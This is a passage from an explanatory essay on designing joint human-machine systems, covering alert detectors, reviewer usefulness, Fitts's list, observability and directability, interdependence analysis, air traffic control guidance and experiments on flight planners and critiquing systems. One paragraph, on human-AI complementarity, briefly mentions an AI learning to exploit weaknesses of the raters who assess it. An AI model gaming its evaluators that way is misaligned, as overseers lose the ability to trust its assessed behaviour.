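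The result also depends on the person having so little time. With about 203 random checks the two detectors would tie, and with 275 checks A would catch 95 emergencies to B's 70. The hospital could also drop the person and respond to every alert from A. It would then catch 60 more emergencies than with random checks, but it would also make 180 needless responses. Dropping the person is better if missing one emergency is worse than making three needless responses, as it surely is for most emergencies.

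Experiments on real operators give the repair mixed support. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz had people do a tracking task while watching a numerical display, with alerts that indicated how likely a signal was. They concluded that the alerts could help people divide their attention without necessarily adding to their workload. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), had student pilots do a tracking task while watching for aircraft on a collision course. They found no overall benefit from adding a "maybe" level to the alerts. In their first experiment, with twelve pilots, the extra level sped up responses when the tracking was easy and slowed them when it was hard. That is discouraging, since people most need help with priorities when they are busy. But three levels are much coarser than a full ranking, so the experiment doesn't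 rule out the repair.

Wickens and Colcombe also challenge the idea that designers should keep false alarms rare. In their study, a system with four false alarms for every miss improved pilots' accuracy and tracking, and they concluded that misses were more harmful than false alarms. They read Sorkin and Woods as showing, by contrast, that a person with a machine does better than the person alone only if the machine's false alarm rate is fairly low. One reason to expect this is the "cry wolf" effect, in which people who hear many false alarms begin to ignore real ones. The pilots did comply less when the alerts became more prone to false alarms.

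This result conflicts less with the hospital example than it seems. More than half of the aircraft in the experiment were on a collision course, so even in the version prone to false alarms, 42 of 58 simple alerts were true. In the hospital, only a tenth of the cases are emergencies, and barely a third of A's alerts are true. Pilots also never had more than four aircraft on the screen. A designer can reasonably set a low criterion where dangerous events are common and people can look at every alert, but most control rooms and hospital wards are not like that.

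### How a better machine changes the person

The person in the hospital example works equally hard with either detector, but real people may not. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a recruiter who sees a machine's prediction and can either follow it or work to find the right answer. If avoiding that work is worth a tenth of a correct decision to the recruiter, they will do it only when the prediction is less than 90% likely to be right. Decisions are always right with a useless machine, because the recruiter always does the work, and with a perfect machine, because its predictions are always right. With a machine in between, the recruiter sometimes accepts a prediction that is 92% likely to be right, and 8% of those decisions are wrong. Joint accuracy therefore falls and then rises again as the machine improves.

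The curve starts at the top because Dell'Acqua assumes that effort guarantees a correct answer. He admits this is unrealistic and says a more realistic curve would start lower but still have the dip.

He then hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 resumes each and randomly assigned them AI help of different quality. Those with the better AI spent less time on the resumes and were less accurate than those with the worse one. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, reads the paper's tables as showing that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time alone, 75.4% with an AI that was right 75% of the time, and 74.4% with one that was right 85% of the time.

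Collins doubts that even this difference would replicate. The evidence for it was statistically weak, and the recruiters had read differently worded descriptions of the two machines, which may have mattered more than the machines' accuracy. Dell'Acqua worries that recruiters with a good AI stop paying attention, but they would have scored 85% if they had simply accepted every recommendation. On these numbers, Collins is right that recruiters lost more by wrongly overriding the machine than by paying too little attention.

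In a newer model, the loss comes from overrating the machine. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, describe a worker with limited capacity who decides how much effort to put into each project. If the worker knows how good the AI is, a better AI always improves the joint result. A worker who overrates the AI withdraws too much effort, and over some range a better AI then lowers total output. A worker who underrates it still gains from improvements, but more slowly.

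Dell'Acqua's recruiter knows exactly how good the machine is, but their joint accuracy can still fall. Qi and Wang's worker spends the saved effort on more projects, and they measure the total across those projects. Dell'Acqua instead measures accuracy on a fixed set of resumes and doesn't count the time the recruiter saves. A machine could therefore increase both the number of good decisions per day and the error rate, so managers who track different measures could disagree about whether to use it.

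Paying people to stay alert becomes harder as the machine improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) considers workers who label data with an AI assistant, where the final label is wrong only if the AI errs and the worker fails to notice. Suppose a careful check catches every error and takes effort the worker values at $1. If the employer pays only for correct labels and the AI errs once in ten cases, the bonus for a correct label must be at least $10 to make checking worthwhile. If the AI errs once in a thousand cases, the bonus must be at least $1,000. The required bonus grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes related work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call the problem the human-AI contracting paradox. Employers can avoid this problem by paying for something other than accuracy, but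 they then have to find a way to observe effort.

Another response is to train the machine for its place in the joint system. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, assume a user who accepts the AI's answer when it is confident enough and otherwise solves the problem alone. The AI's accuracy on the cases the user solves alone then doesn't matter, so it can be worth giving up some of that accuracy to do better on the rest. This worked on one artificial dataset, where a simple classifier trained for the team lost about 16 points of accuracy and the measured value of the team's decisions rose from 0.593 to 0.654. But on all four real datasets, which covered lending, recidivism and deaths in hospital, the measured value fell, although the expected value that the training optimized mostly rose. The users were also simulated. The principle seems sound,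 but these results give a designer little reason to pick the less accurate machine.

### When is the human filter useless?

A reviewer helps only if they correct more errors than they introduce. Suppose a machine answers yes-or-no questions, and its reviewer overrides 80% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. If the machine is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 80 errors and spoils 45 right answers, raising joint accuracy from 90% to 93.5%. If a better machine is right in 990 cases, the same reviewer corrects 8 errors and spoils about 50 right answers. Joint accuracy rises to about 94.8%, well below the 99% the machine would achieve alone.

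In general, the more accurate the machine is, the better the reviewer must be at telling its wrong answers from its right ones. If the machine is right nine times for every error, the reviewer improves the results only by being more than nine times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. If it is right 99 times for every error, that figure rises to 99. The reviewer in the example is 16 times as likely to override a wrong answer, and so stops helping once the machine is right about 94% of the time. This assumes that all errors are equally bad. If missed infections are much worse than needless pages, a reviewer who mostly catches missed infections can be worth keeping even when the machine is more accurate than that.

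A sensible reviewer would override the machine less often as it improved, but could still add little once it was much better than the reviewer. Meyer and Kuchar calculate that a person with a d′ of 1 can raise the combined d′ only from the machine's 2 to about 2.06, even if the person weighs the alerts perfectly and has independent information. With equal numbers of signals and non-signals, that gain is less than one more correct decision in a hundred. In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, though, people generally relied too little on good aids and too much on worthless ones. Tong reports a case from a meta-analysis in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%.

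When a task is fixed and has a known right answer, a person who filters the output of a sufficiently accurate machine adds nothing and sometimes does harm. Woods said that joint performance should exceed what the person or the machine could do alone. That is a standard for designers, and a person who only repeats the machine's work less well can't help meet it. To be useful, a reviewer needs information that the machine lacks. For example, a nurse who can see that a patient is confused may catch the software's errors, even if the software is much better on average, because the confusion isn't in the records.

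*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) asks whether people who rate the output of AI systems will still add anything once AI raters are better at it. It gives two reasons to keep them. A mixed team is harder to fool, because an AI that learns to exploit the weaknesses of one kind of rater may not fool the other. And on questions about what people prefer, people are more accurate by definition. The second claim is too strong, since people can be wrong about which choices they will later be glad they made. The first is a good argument for using both kinds of rater, and it could hold even if the human raters were worse on average.

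A hospital may also keep people in practice in case the machine breaks down, even when they no longer improve its answers. This can mean having them work most cases themselves. *The Institutional Window* (2026) presents a "reliability paradox", which it credits to Singh and colleagues. In the model, people learn from cases where the AI fails and lose skill on cases they leave to it. If they learn and forget at the same rate, then to keep their skill they must work 91% of cases themselves when the AI fails one time in ten, and 99% when it fails one time in a hundred. For radiology, the paper puts the share at more than nine in ten.

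These figures assume that people learn nothing from checking a correct answer. *The Institutional Window* relaxes this assumption and finds that the paradox survives unless people learn exactly as much from checking a correct answer as from diagnosing a failure. That is correct, but the effect may be too small to matter. If people learn 90% as much from checking a correct answer, the required share is about 52% for the worse AI and 53% for the better one. Radiologists learned largely on scans that no machine had misread, so 90% seems at least as plausible as zero. Even so, a department that has to work half its cases by hand to keep its skills will save much less from the machine than its accuracy suggests.

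## How is a joint cognitive system designed?

The founders of CSE reject function allocation as a way to design a joint system. Designers who combine people and machines usually begin with function allocation, in which they list the tasks and assign each one to the person or the machine, whichever does it better.

Its best-known guide is a list of 11 statements in a 1951 report on air traffic control, which the psychologist Paul Fitts edited. According to the list, people are better than machines at detecting faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a lot of information and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and using judgment. Machines are better than people at responding quickly and applying great force smoothly, doing routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once. Researchers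 later nicknamed such lists MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that Fitts's field set out to make people as reliable as the machines it compared them with, through training, design and automation. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (2011) shows that the 1951 report was more careful than that. Fitts and his co-authors warned that a pilot who relies on the autopilot may lose the skill of flying by hand. They also urged "great caution" in assuming that people can monitor a complex machine and take over when it breaks down. Even so, Fitts said in 1962 that he had fallen into a trap by making the list, and he called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

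Several entries are now out of date, because machines perceive patterns very well and learn general rules from examples, which is inductive reasoning. The 1951 group partly anticipated this and wrote that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do. But correcting the list would not satisfy the critics in CSE, who object to the comparison itself.

### The substitution myth

Dekker and Woods (2002) argue in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* that function allocation rests on the "substitution myth", the belief that a machine can take over a task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. They see the important effects of automation as qualitative. Because automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, they argue, a list of which tasks go to people and which to machines can't describe the result.

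Suppose a nurse reads every patient's chart twice a night for signs of infection, and the hospital gives this task to software. The nurse now has to judge whether each alert is real, learn which kinds of patient the software gets wrong, and explain to a doctor why an alert seemed safe to ignore. The nurse has also lost a way to notice that a patient has stopped drinking, which nobody had listed as part of the task.

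Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, draw the same lesson from the grounding of the ship *Royal Majesty*, which they reconstructed from the crew's point of view. Owners buy automation for the promised quantitative gains of fewer errors, less workload and more efficiency, and then find that it has changed the kind of work done on the bridge. Johnson and Vera (2019), in *No AI Is an Island*, add that automation rarely replaces people outright. People usually still set the goals, watch for anomalies and act as the backup when the automation fails.

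A new machine probably doesn't always transform the work around it. A hospital can replace a slow printer with a fast one and little else will change. But a designer can't know beforehand that a given machine will have so little effect, and machines that make judgments are the least likely to.

In the same year, Hoffman, Feltovich and colleagues (2002) offered an "un-Fitts list" as an alternative in *A rose by any other name...would probably be given an acronym*. They thought the original list dwelt on human shortcomings and encouraged designers to patch them. Their own list begins with people's adaptability, creativity and awareness of context. It describes how machines can extend these strengths and how people keep machines tuned to the real world, which is more useful to a designer than a judgment about which is better.

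The un-Fitts list shares a weakness with the list it replaces. It credits people with a standing advantage in reading context, so it will become outdated, as the old list did, if machines get better at that. Woods helped to write the un-Fitts list, although he and Dekker reject the idea that people and computers have "fixed strengths and weaknesses".

### Who does what?

De Winter and Dodou think the critics haven't given designers a way to decide whether to automate a particular function. They grant that theories about how people and machines complement each other give broad insight into what a designer should consider, but they find such theories too hard to test and no help with that decision. They cite Lintern, himself a cognitive systems engineer, who wrote that nobody who wants to work with engineers can seriously give up a concrete interest in function allocation. Researchers still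 study it. In *Fitts' List Revisited*, Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025) report an experiment on function allocation in a physical task that a person and a robot do together.

Lintern is right that somebody still has to decide what the machine may do by itself, such as whether the infection software may page a doctor. Dekker and Woods want designers to ask how to make people and machines "get along together", but making the software work well with a nurse doesn't answer that question.

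De Winter and Dodou's defense of Fitts's list doesn't settle it, either. They treat the list as a scientific theory, which should explain the allocations people have already made, and say explicitly that its aim is not to guide engineering decisions. They also say its main insight is that a function "must be automated" if the machine surpasses the human. In the hospital with 1,000 cases, that rule would assign the detection of emergencies to the more sensitive detector, regardless of how many alerts one person has time to check. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) quote an old observation by the organizational theorists March, Simon and Guetzkow that the assignment problem, taken literally, eliminates problems of coordination. Designers need to assign functions and also work out what coordination the assignment will require.

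### Observability and directability

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, name two properties that make coordination possible, observability and directability. A machine is observable if its users can see what it is doing and will do next, in relation to the process they are all working on. It is directable if users can redirect it fluently when they see a need to step in. Christoffersen and Woods suspect that many joint systems without these properties work only because resourceful people make up for uncommunicative machines.

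They insist that designers build in both properties from the beginning. One practical reason is that if a program never represents its next step in a form it could display, nobody can add a useful display later without rebuilding the program.

The best worked examples come from a robotics competition that DARPA, the US defense research agency, held in a simulated disaster area. Johnson and colleagues describe the system they helped build for it, in which an operator worked at a distance with a humanoid robot. Before the robot moved its arm, the operator saw a virtual arm in the position the real one would take, colored green if the robot could reach that position and red if it couldn't. This made the robot's limits observable. The operator could also drag the virtual arm to a better position, which made the robot directable without anyone having to control six joints separately.

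Operators used the virtual arm for 99% of their arm commands when connecting a hose. The team still kept the old joint-by-joint controls, and Johnson and colleagues say that three of the five runs would have failed without them. A designer who looked only at how often people used each control would have removed the joint-by-joint controls.

Johnson and colleagues cite a field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen (2007) as an example of failed observability. A team of scientists sent commands to a robot in a desert but couldn't watch it carry them out. When something went wrong, they lacked the context to work out what had happened, and they were often puzzled by the robot's decisions.

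The Boeing 737 MAX is the standard example of a failure of directability. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, recount how its automation kept pushing the nose down while the pilots persistently tried to retake control. Two aircraft crashed and 346 people died. The crews could tell that the nose was going down, but this helped little when their efforts to override the automation failed.

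Johnson and colleagues add a third property, predictability, which means that each party's actions are regular enough for the others to rely on when they plan their own. They also treat all three properties as mutual, so a robot may need to observe and predict its operator too. Too much information can be as big a problem as too little, so they advise designers to aim for enough of each property to support the coordination the task needs.

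### Interdependence analysis

How much is enough depends on the task, and Johnson and colleagues find it with a procedure called interdependence analysis. They define interdependence as the set of relationships that people and machines use to manage their dependencies in joint activity. A dependency is "hard" if one party can't do the work without the other, and "soft" if one party could manage alone but does better with help, such as a warning or a progress report. They suspect that great teams differ from good ones mostly in how well they handle soft dependencies.

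The procedure has five steps:

1. Break the task into subtasks, and list the knowledge, skills and abilities that each one requires.
2. List the possible arrangements of roles. In each arrangement one party performs the subtask and the others may support it.
3. Rate the performer. Green means able to do the subtask, yellow means not fully reliable, orange means having some of the capacity but not enough, and red means having none.
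4. Rate each supporter. Green means help that would make the work more efficient, yellow means help that would make it more reliable, orange means help that the performer can't do without, and red means no help is possible.
5. Choose which relationships to support, and derive from them what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct.

Their small example comes from Terrence Fong's work on a robot that drives itself across rough ground. The robot avoids obstacles well but sometimes misjudges whether it can pass one. In the table, the ratings for that judgment follow their account, and the human ratings for the other two subtasks are illustrative.

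| Subtask | Robot performs | Human supports | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect an obstacle | Green | Red | Robot works alone |
| Judge whether it is passable | Yellow | Yellow | Human help is optional and makes the judgment more reliable |
| Drive past or around it | Green | Red | Robot works alone |

Suppose the designer decides to support the human in helping the robot judge an obstacle. The human has to see the obstacle to judge it, so the robot must make it observable. The human's answer has to change what the robot does, so the robot must be directable at that point. The robot must also be predictable, so that the human can count on it to ask before it drives on. The robot, in turn, has to receive the answer and recognize when none is coming. Fong met these requirements with a handheld computer that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. If nobody answered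 in time, the robot decided for itself.

A designer using Fitts's list would have stopped much earlier. Because people are better at judgment, the designer would assign the judging to the human and the driving to the robot, and leave someone else to think of the picture, the question and the time limit. The first half of interdependence analysis is still a kind of function allocation, since someone has to rate who can do what. But the ratings apply to one robot and one task at a given stage of development, and the designer is expected to change them as the design changes.

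The example also has a gap, because Fong's robot asks for help only when it is uncertain. If it confidently mistakes a rock for tall grass, the human never sees the picture. A designer using the analysis could still notice this problem, but the table doesn't show it, because a single yellow rating covers both the errors the robot is uncertain about and those it isn't.

In the competition, the ratings helped the team decide where to spend nine months of work. The simulation delayed every signal by at least half a second, so an operator could contribute little to the robot's balance, and the team worked hard on a reliable walking program. Recognizing the hose was easy for a person and hard for the robot, so the team didn't try to automate it. The operator and the robot could each position the hand for a grasp, but neither was fully reliable, so the team supported both.

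They also learned that a design choice can undo a relationship they needed. To automate the grasp, they recorded a successful sequence of actions and had the robot play it back. This failed repeatedly because the robot couldn't check its own grip, and playing the whole recording at once kept the operator from checking it. They then had the robot play one step at a time and show each step beforehand. This worked better, but when a step went wrong, the operator had to abandon the recording and make a new one. The method worked well enough only once operators could change, repeat or skip a step. The second version was observable but not directable, which suggests that designers can't substitute one property for the other.

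The team used 50 such recordings in the five hose runs of the competition, and half of them ran without intervention. Eight failed, and the operators recovered each time. This took a lot of attention, since operators paused a recording about nine times per run and corrected it about seven times. One trained operator with one robot could give that much attention, but a nurse with twenty patients could not.

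Johnson and colleagues admit that a creative designer could have invented these features without their method. They claim only that the method is repeatable and gives designers criteria for judging what they build. It also makes designers look for the consequences of any help they add. A guide dog gives a blind person a way to navigate, but the person then needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Any remedy may create a new dependency, so the designer has to recheck the table after each change.

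### Fourteen heuristics

Few product teams will do a full interdependence analysis for every screen. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo offer a quicker method, fourteen heuristics (rules of thumb) that practitioners can use to examine a design, as usability experts already do with websites. They think the usual usability rules cover actions and responses well but give little support for the thinking that people and machines do together. Their heuristics support five functions of this joint thinking.

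| Function | What it involves | One of its heuristics |
|---|---|---|
| Event detection | Noticing changes that matter | Make signals easy to identify and to tell apart, even in noise |
| Sensemaking | Working out what is going on | Show current data beside past values and expected ones |
| Adaptability | Changing course as conditions change | Interrupt people no more forcefully than necessary |
| Perspective-shifting | Moving between views of a situation | Show the big picture and the details together |
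| Coordination | Fitting actions to one another | Show which mode the machine is in and what will change it |

People need context to interpret a number. For example, a marathon runner in hospital may have a resting heart rate so low that it keeps setting off the alarm. A nurse who sees only the alarm has to investigate each time, but one who sees the current rate beside the runner's normal rate can tell that the threshold is wrong for this patient.

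The heuristic about interruptions comes with a scale of assertiveness. At the lowest level, the technology does nothing. At successively higher levels, it displays information neutrally, highlights some of it, recommends something, interrupts until someone responds, blocks further work until some condition is met, and finally takes over. The infection software could be designed for almost any level, from displaying a column of temperatures to ordering antibiotics by itself. Jalaeian and colleagues count any technology that makes an inference as at least moderately assertive, which would include software that only displays a risk score. Their reason is that a misleading inference can degrade a person's judgment even when the person is free to ignore it.

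Another heuristic addresses the gap in Fong's design. Jalaeian and colleagues say that automation can't reliably detect when its interpretation no longer matches the world, so its display must let people discover mismatches it has missed. For example, mud on a car's sensors may make a clear road register as full of obstacles. A display that showed the camera image beside the car's interpretation would give the driver a chance to notice. Fong's robot could similarly send pictures of obstacles it had identified with high confidence, though someone would then have to look at many more pictures.

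The rule "Defer to people" is harder to accept as written. Jalaeian and colleagues argue that people are responsible for what the system does, so they must always be able to take full control of it. That would have been a good rule for the 737 MAX. But the operator of the humanoid robot could not have taken over its balance, because the robot would have fallen before a correction arrived. Johnson and colleagues' procedure gives this case a red rating, which leaves independent operation as the only option. The operator can still decide whether the robot should walk at all, so the most sensible reading of the rule seems to be that people should control the decision to rely on a machine, even where they can't control each of its movements.

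A related heuristic is that people need the time to intervene as well as the means. If a nurse's other duties leave no time to question the software, an override button exposes the nurse to blame for the software's errors without providing any real control over them.

Jalaeian and colleagues reviewed 120 articles and drew a set of requirements from them. Eight practitioners used the requirements to evaluate five designs, and the group then revised the requirements. Thirteen more practitioners each applied the revised set to two technologies, scoring every heuristic from 1 (clearly violated) to 5 (clearly applied) and explaining their scores. The group then revised the wording again.

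This process showed that practitioners can use the heuristics, and it helped make them clearer. It didn't show that designs with higher scores lead to better joint performance, and Jalaeian and colleagues say that the heuristics still need empirical evaluation. That would require testing people and technology together, such as with the Joint Activity Testing that Morey and Rayo have developed. For now, the heuristics are best treated as a checklist of problems that experienced researchers have seen.

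### A new system in the control room

Air traffic control, the subject of Fitts's 1951 report, is also the field whose practitioners have most explicitly adopted the joint view. In its guidance *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024), the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) objects to the "levels of automation" used in European air traffic research because the highest level removes the operator. It recommends abandoning such scales and talking about "technology" instead of "automation". But it quotes with approval the advice in Fitts's report that human roles should be active rather than passive.

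IFATCA proposes four steps to take before any new system goes live. Software for dividing airspace is a good test case, although IFATCA does not discuss it in these steps. Controllers manage airspace in sectors, and a supervisor decides when to split a busy sector in two or merge quiet ones. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposed AI system that would predict when a change is needed and either recommend it or carry it out.

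The first step is to question the project's rationale. IFATCA's questions include whether the project solves the right problem, whether operators have the appropriate level of control, and what they need to know to manage the technology in abnormal conditions. For the sector software, the project team would have to say whether a supervisor may refuse or delay a split.

In the second step, the team rates the technology's effect on ten official competencies of controllers, from −2 (strongly negative) to +2 (strongly positive). The software might get +1 for workload management, because splits would happen early enough, and −1 for situational awareness, because supervisors would no longer work out the coming traffic themselves. IFATCA concedes that the "real problem" is who does the rating. Designers know the technology and controllers know the work, but controllers who oppose a project may give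 it low ratings. IFATCA also gives no rule for weighing a gain in one competency against a loss in another.

The third step, cognitive task analysis, is a study of how people actually do the work. Specialists ask controllers which information mattered most, when they improvised and how they catch errors. They also observe the controllers at work, since users don't always give a full account. Such a study might reveal that supervisors sometimes delay a split because the only free controller has just finished an exhausting hour. The software's data may show that the controller is on the roster but not how tiring that hour was.

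In the last step, the team tests the system on realistic traffic, including in bad weather, and gradually raises the load to the maximum. Storms are a demanding test because pilots ask to fly around them, and each detour makes one flight safer but complicates the traffic for controllers.

IFATCA's appendix repeats requirements for observability and directability from Woods and Hollnagel, including that people should be able to see a system's future activities and redirect them as a situation escalates. Whether a control room meets these requirements depends on timing. Mussi and colleagues describe a measure from electricity grids called the "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time an action takes. Suppose the software expects an overload at 3:00 and opening a new sector takes 20 minutes. The last time to decide is then 2:40. If the supervisor first sees the plan at 2:45,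 the plan is observable, but it is too late to choose a different split and have it ready by 3:00. Lundberg and Johansson usefully advise looking for the points in time where person and machine connect.

Controllers have a stake in how these systems are designed. IFATCA's process starts from the premises that eliminating human operators is "simply not feasible" and that the operator must always stay in control. A team that followed the four steps could therefore find that a particular system is badly designed, but it would have trouble concluding that a task no longer needs a controller. IFATCA describes its findings as exploratory and "pending further validation".

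### Would the label change the requirements?

Most of the requirements follow from the task and from what each party can do, so they don't depend on what the software is called. Suppose one control room calls its sector software a tool and another calls the same software a teammate. Opening a sector takes 20 minutes in both rooms, and both supervisors need to see the forecast and the planned split, predict when the software will act, and be able to stop it before the last time to decide.

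One decision that might change is what the machine should know about the person. Johnson and colleagues want observability to work in both directions, so the software might track how busy the supervisor is and hold back a minor suggestion. A designer who thinks of the software as a teammate will probably consider this earlier than one who thinks of it as a tool, who may never consider it. But the tool view doesn't rule it out, and a designer who fills in the supporter's column of the table for both parties should think of it under either label.

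Authority is the requirement most likely to change. Under Shneiderman's rule that people preview and start each action, the software may recommend a split but not carry one out. A defender of teaming could let it act as backup when the supervisor is overloaded and doesn't respond. The heuristics are closer to Shneiderman's view, although Jalaeian and colleagues describe good technology both as a "supportive tool" and as a team player. In interdependence analysis, the designer decides. Fong's robot decides for itself when nobody answers its question in time, whereas a strict defender of the tool view would make it stop and wait.

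## Do people and machines designed as one system perform better?

Interdependence analysis, the fourteen heuristics and IFATCA's four steps give designers methods to follow, but even a thorough method can produce systems that perform no better than ordinary ones. Some experiments measure how much the arrangement matters by having similar people use the same machine under different arrangements. Others compare people and machine working together with each working alone. Few experiments compare a system designed by CSE methods with one designed another way, although that comparison would answer the question most directly.

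### Thirty pilots and a flight planner

Airlines plan a route before takeoff, but storms, traffic and medical emergencies often force a change during the flight. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) tested three versions of a program that helps with such changes. The work was part of Layton's doctoral research, and Woods sat on the dissertation committee.

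All three versions gave pilots the same map, weather reports, forecasts and estimates of fuel and arrival time. They differed in who proposed a new route:

- **Sketching.** The pilot clicked from one navigation point to the next, and the computer worked out the fuel, the times and the best altitudes.
- **On request.** The pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
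- **Automatic.** The computer also proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem, on the assumption that the pilot wanted no turbulence and no rain.

Thirty airline pilots took part, ten with each version. They trained for about an hour and a half and then worked through the same four cases.

Layton and colleagues wanted to expose a weakness in the program, which treated weather forecasts as certain. This made it "brittle", meaning that it worked well in situations its designers had foreseen but could fail badly in others. In the third case, a summer flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the automatic version suggested a route that ran east between two severe thunderstorms that might merge. Four of the ten pilots with that version chose the route, as did three with the on-request version and one who sketched.

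Layton and colleagues conclude that a design can "induce 40% of the pilots" to choose a poor plan. This overstates the effect, because one pilot in ten chose the same plan without any suggestion, so the automatic suggestion accounts for at most three in ten. The groups were also small. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about three times in ten (exact test of four in ten against one in ten, p ≈ 0.30).

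The first case gives stronger evidence that the arrangement matters. All 30 pilots went north around a line of storms between Portland and the Chicago area. Of the 20 who could get a suggestion from the computer, 18 took its route, which turned south again close to the forecast storm. Only two of the ten who sketched routes took it, and six stayed farther north. Chance would rarely produce differences this large (p < 0.004). The design therefore changed what pilots did, but because all of these routes were reasonable, the case doesn't show that anyone did worse.

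The pilots' comments as they thought aloud help explain the difference. Those who sketched a route had to choose one leg at a time. At one navigation point they had to decide whether to turn toward the destination, so they zoomed in on the map, where the shorter leg passed near the storm. Some then began to wonder whether the storm would move. The other pilots saw a finished route on a map of the whole country and thought it looked fine.

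Layton and colleagues therefore think "overreliance" is too shallow an explanation. The third case supports them, because nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out more than one kind of route in detail, compared with five of those who sketched. Several considered the better western route, rejected it because of moderate turbulence in the last third of the flight, and chose the computer's suggestion instead. They ruled out a route because of one drawback instead of comparing the routes as wholes, so a warning not to trust the computer too much might not have helped them.

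Sketching also had drawbacks. In the second case, a flight from Oakland to Joliet, strong headwinds made it slower to pass south of a storm. Four of the ten pilots who sketched went south anyway, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three of the ten never looked at the winds. In the third case, one pilot sketched a route around the entire storm that used 24% more fuel than the western route.

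| Version | Avoided the slower route in the second case | Avoided the poor eastern route in the third case |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| On request | At least 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Automatic | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Computer's automatic suggestion, with no pilot | Yes | No |

The best version depends on how often the computer is wrong and how serious its errors are. Suppose one flight in 100 resembles the third case and the rest resemble the second. If the rates in the table held, the automatic version would be better than sketching unless the poor eastern route was more than 132 times as bad as wasting eight minutes and 3% of the fuel. If one flight in ten resembled the third case, that threshold would fall to 12. A route between two severe storms could easily be that bad if a crew flew it to the end, though most crews would probably turn away as the storms closed in.

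This is why Layton and colleagues think that telling designers to avoid automation so that people stay involved is too simple. They suggest having the computer find the best route on each side of a storm and letting the pilot compare them. That might combine the computer's ability to search with the pilot's doubts about the forecast. They didn't test the idea, and they warn that pilots might fixate on the routes the computer offers and miss a better one.

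Even these researchers didn't predict all the effects of their designs. They expected automatic suggestions to make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but not that this would affect the first case. A design team that rates a system only on paper, as in IFATCA's second step, could easily make the same kind of mistake.

### Machines that criticize

A critiquing system checks a solution after a person proposes it and points out any faults it finds. DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defense research center, defines such a system as a program that takes a description of the problem and the user's partial or final solution, and produces a critique of that solution. This is close to the help Woods wanted in place of the computer consultant.

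Suppose a doctor orders an antibiotic for an infected patient. A system that recommends the drug has to know things such as the likely bacteria, local resistance patterns and the state of the patient's kidneys. A critic can be useful if it knows only that the patient is allergic to penicillin and that the drug ordered is a penicillin. DRDC Valcartier therefore thinks critics suit open-ended fields where nobody can program all the necessary knowledge, and users who are unwilling to give up the decision.

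In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) tested a critic on medical technologists, who identify antibodies in patients' blood because some of them attack donated red cells in a transfusion. One group solved four cases with the critic, and the other solved the same cases without decision support. The group with the critic misdiagnosed fewer cases, a difference that chance alone would produce less than once in 200,000 trials.

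In one case where the critic's knowledge was not fully adequate, the group that used it still tended to do better. Pilots who received automatic suggestions tended to do worse when the flight planner's knowledge failed. Guerlain and colleagues explain that users of a critic do the task themselves, so the computer can check their reasoning for errors and they have a basis for judging its objections.

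That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. It compared using a critic with having no help, so it shows that the critic was useful but not that it was better than a recommendation. The comparison with the flight planner involves different people doing different work. A fairer test would put the same medical knowledge into two programs, one that criticizes and one that recommends, and include cases the knowledge doesn't cover.

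Critics also have disadvantages. They save little labor, since the person has to do the task before the critic can check it. And when a critic gives no warning, the user can't tell whether the plan passed its checks or none of its rules applied. If the doctor comes to treat the lack of a warning as approval, an allergy missing from the record becomes more dangerous than it was without the critic. A critic should therefore show what it has checked, which is the observability that Christoffersen and Woods ask for.

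### Helping people reason or giving them the answer

*Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (Zhang and Reicherts, 2025) draws a similar contrast for newer systems. With end-to-end support, the AI produces a finished answer, which the user accepts, rejects or edits. With process-oriented support, the AI helps with the hardest parts of reaching an answer, but users reach it themselves. Critiquing is one form of process-oriented support, but other forms can begin before the user has proposed anything.

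In one of their studies, pilots had to divert a flight to another airport. The hardest part was collecting and combining information from many sources. The process-oriented system kept an up-to-date table of the surrounding airports and highlighted possible limitations at each. Pilots accepted this system more readily than one that recommended an airport, and they were less likely to rely on it too heavily. Decisions took about as long with either system.

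Pilots decided faster only when they had both the table and a recommendation. Zhang and Reicherts think the pilots no longer had to stop and review the recommendation, because the table had already helped them understand the options. The result suggests that recommendations work better when people get them while reasoning through a decision. It also gives some support to Layton and colleagues' untested idea of having the computer suggest routes that the pilot must compare.

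Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues later tested the contrast with language models. Participants had to invest in a selection of exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of assets that people can buy like shares, to suit a given investor's profile. An assistant called RecommendAI told them which funds to buy and briefly explained why. Another, ExtendAI, first asked them to write down their plan and reasons, then inserted feedback into their text, pointing out factors they might have missed.

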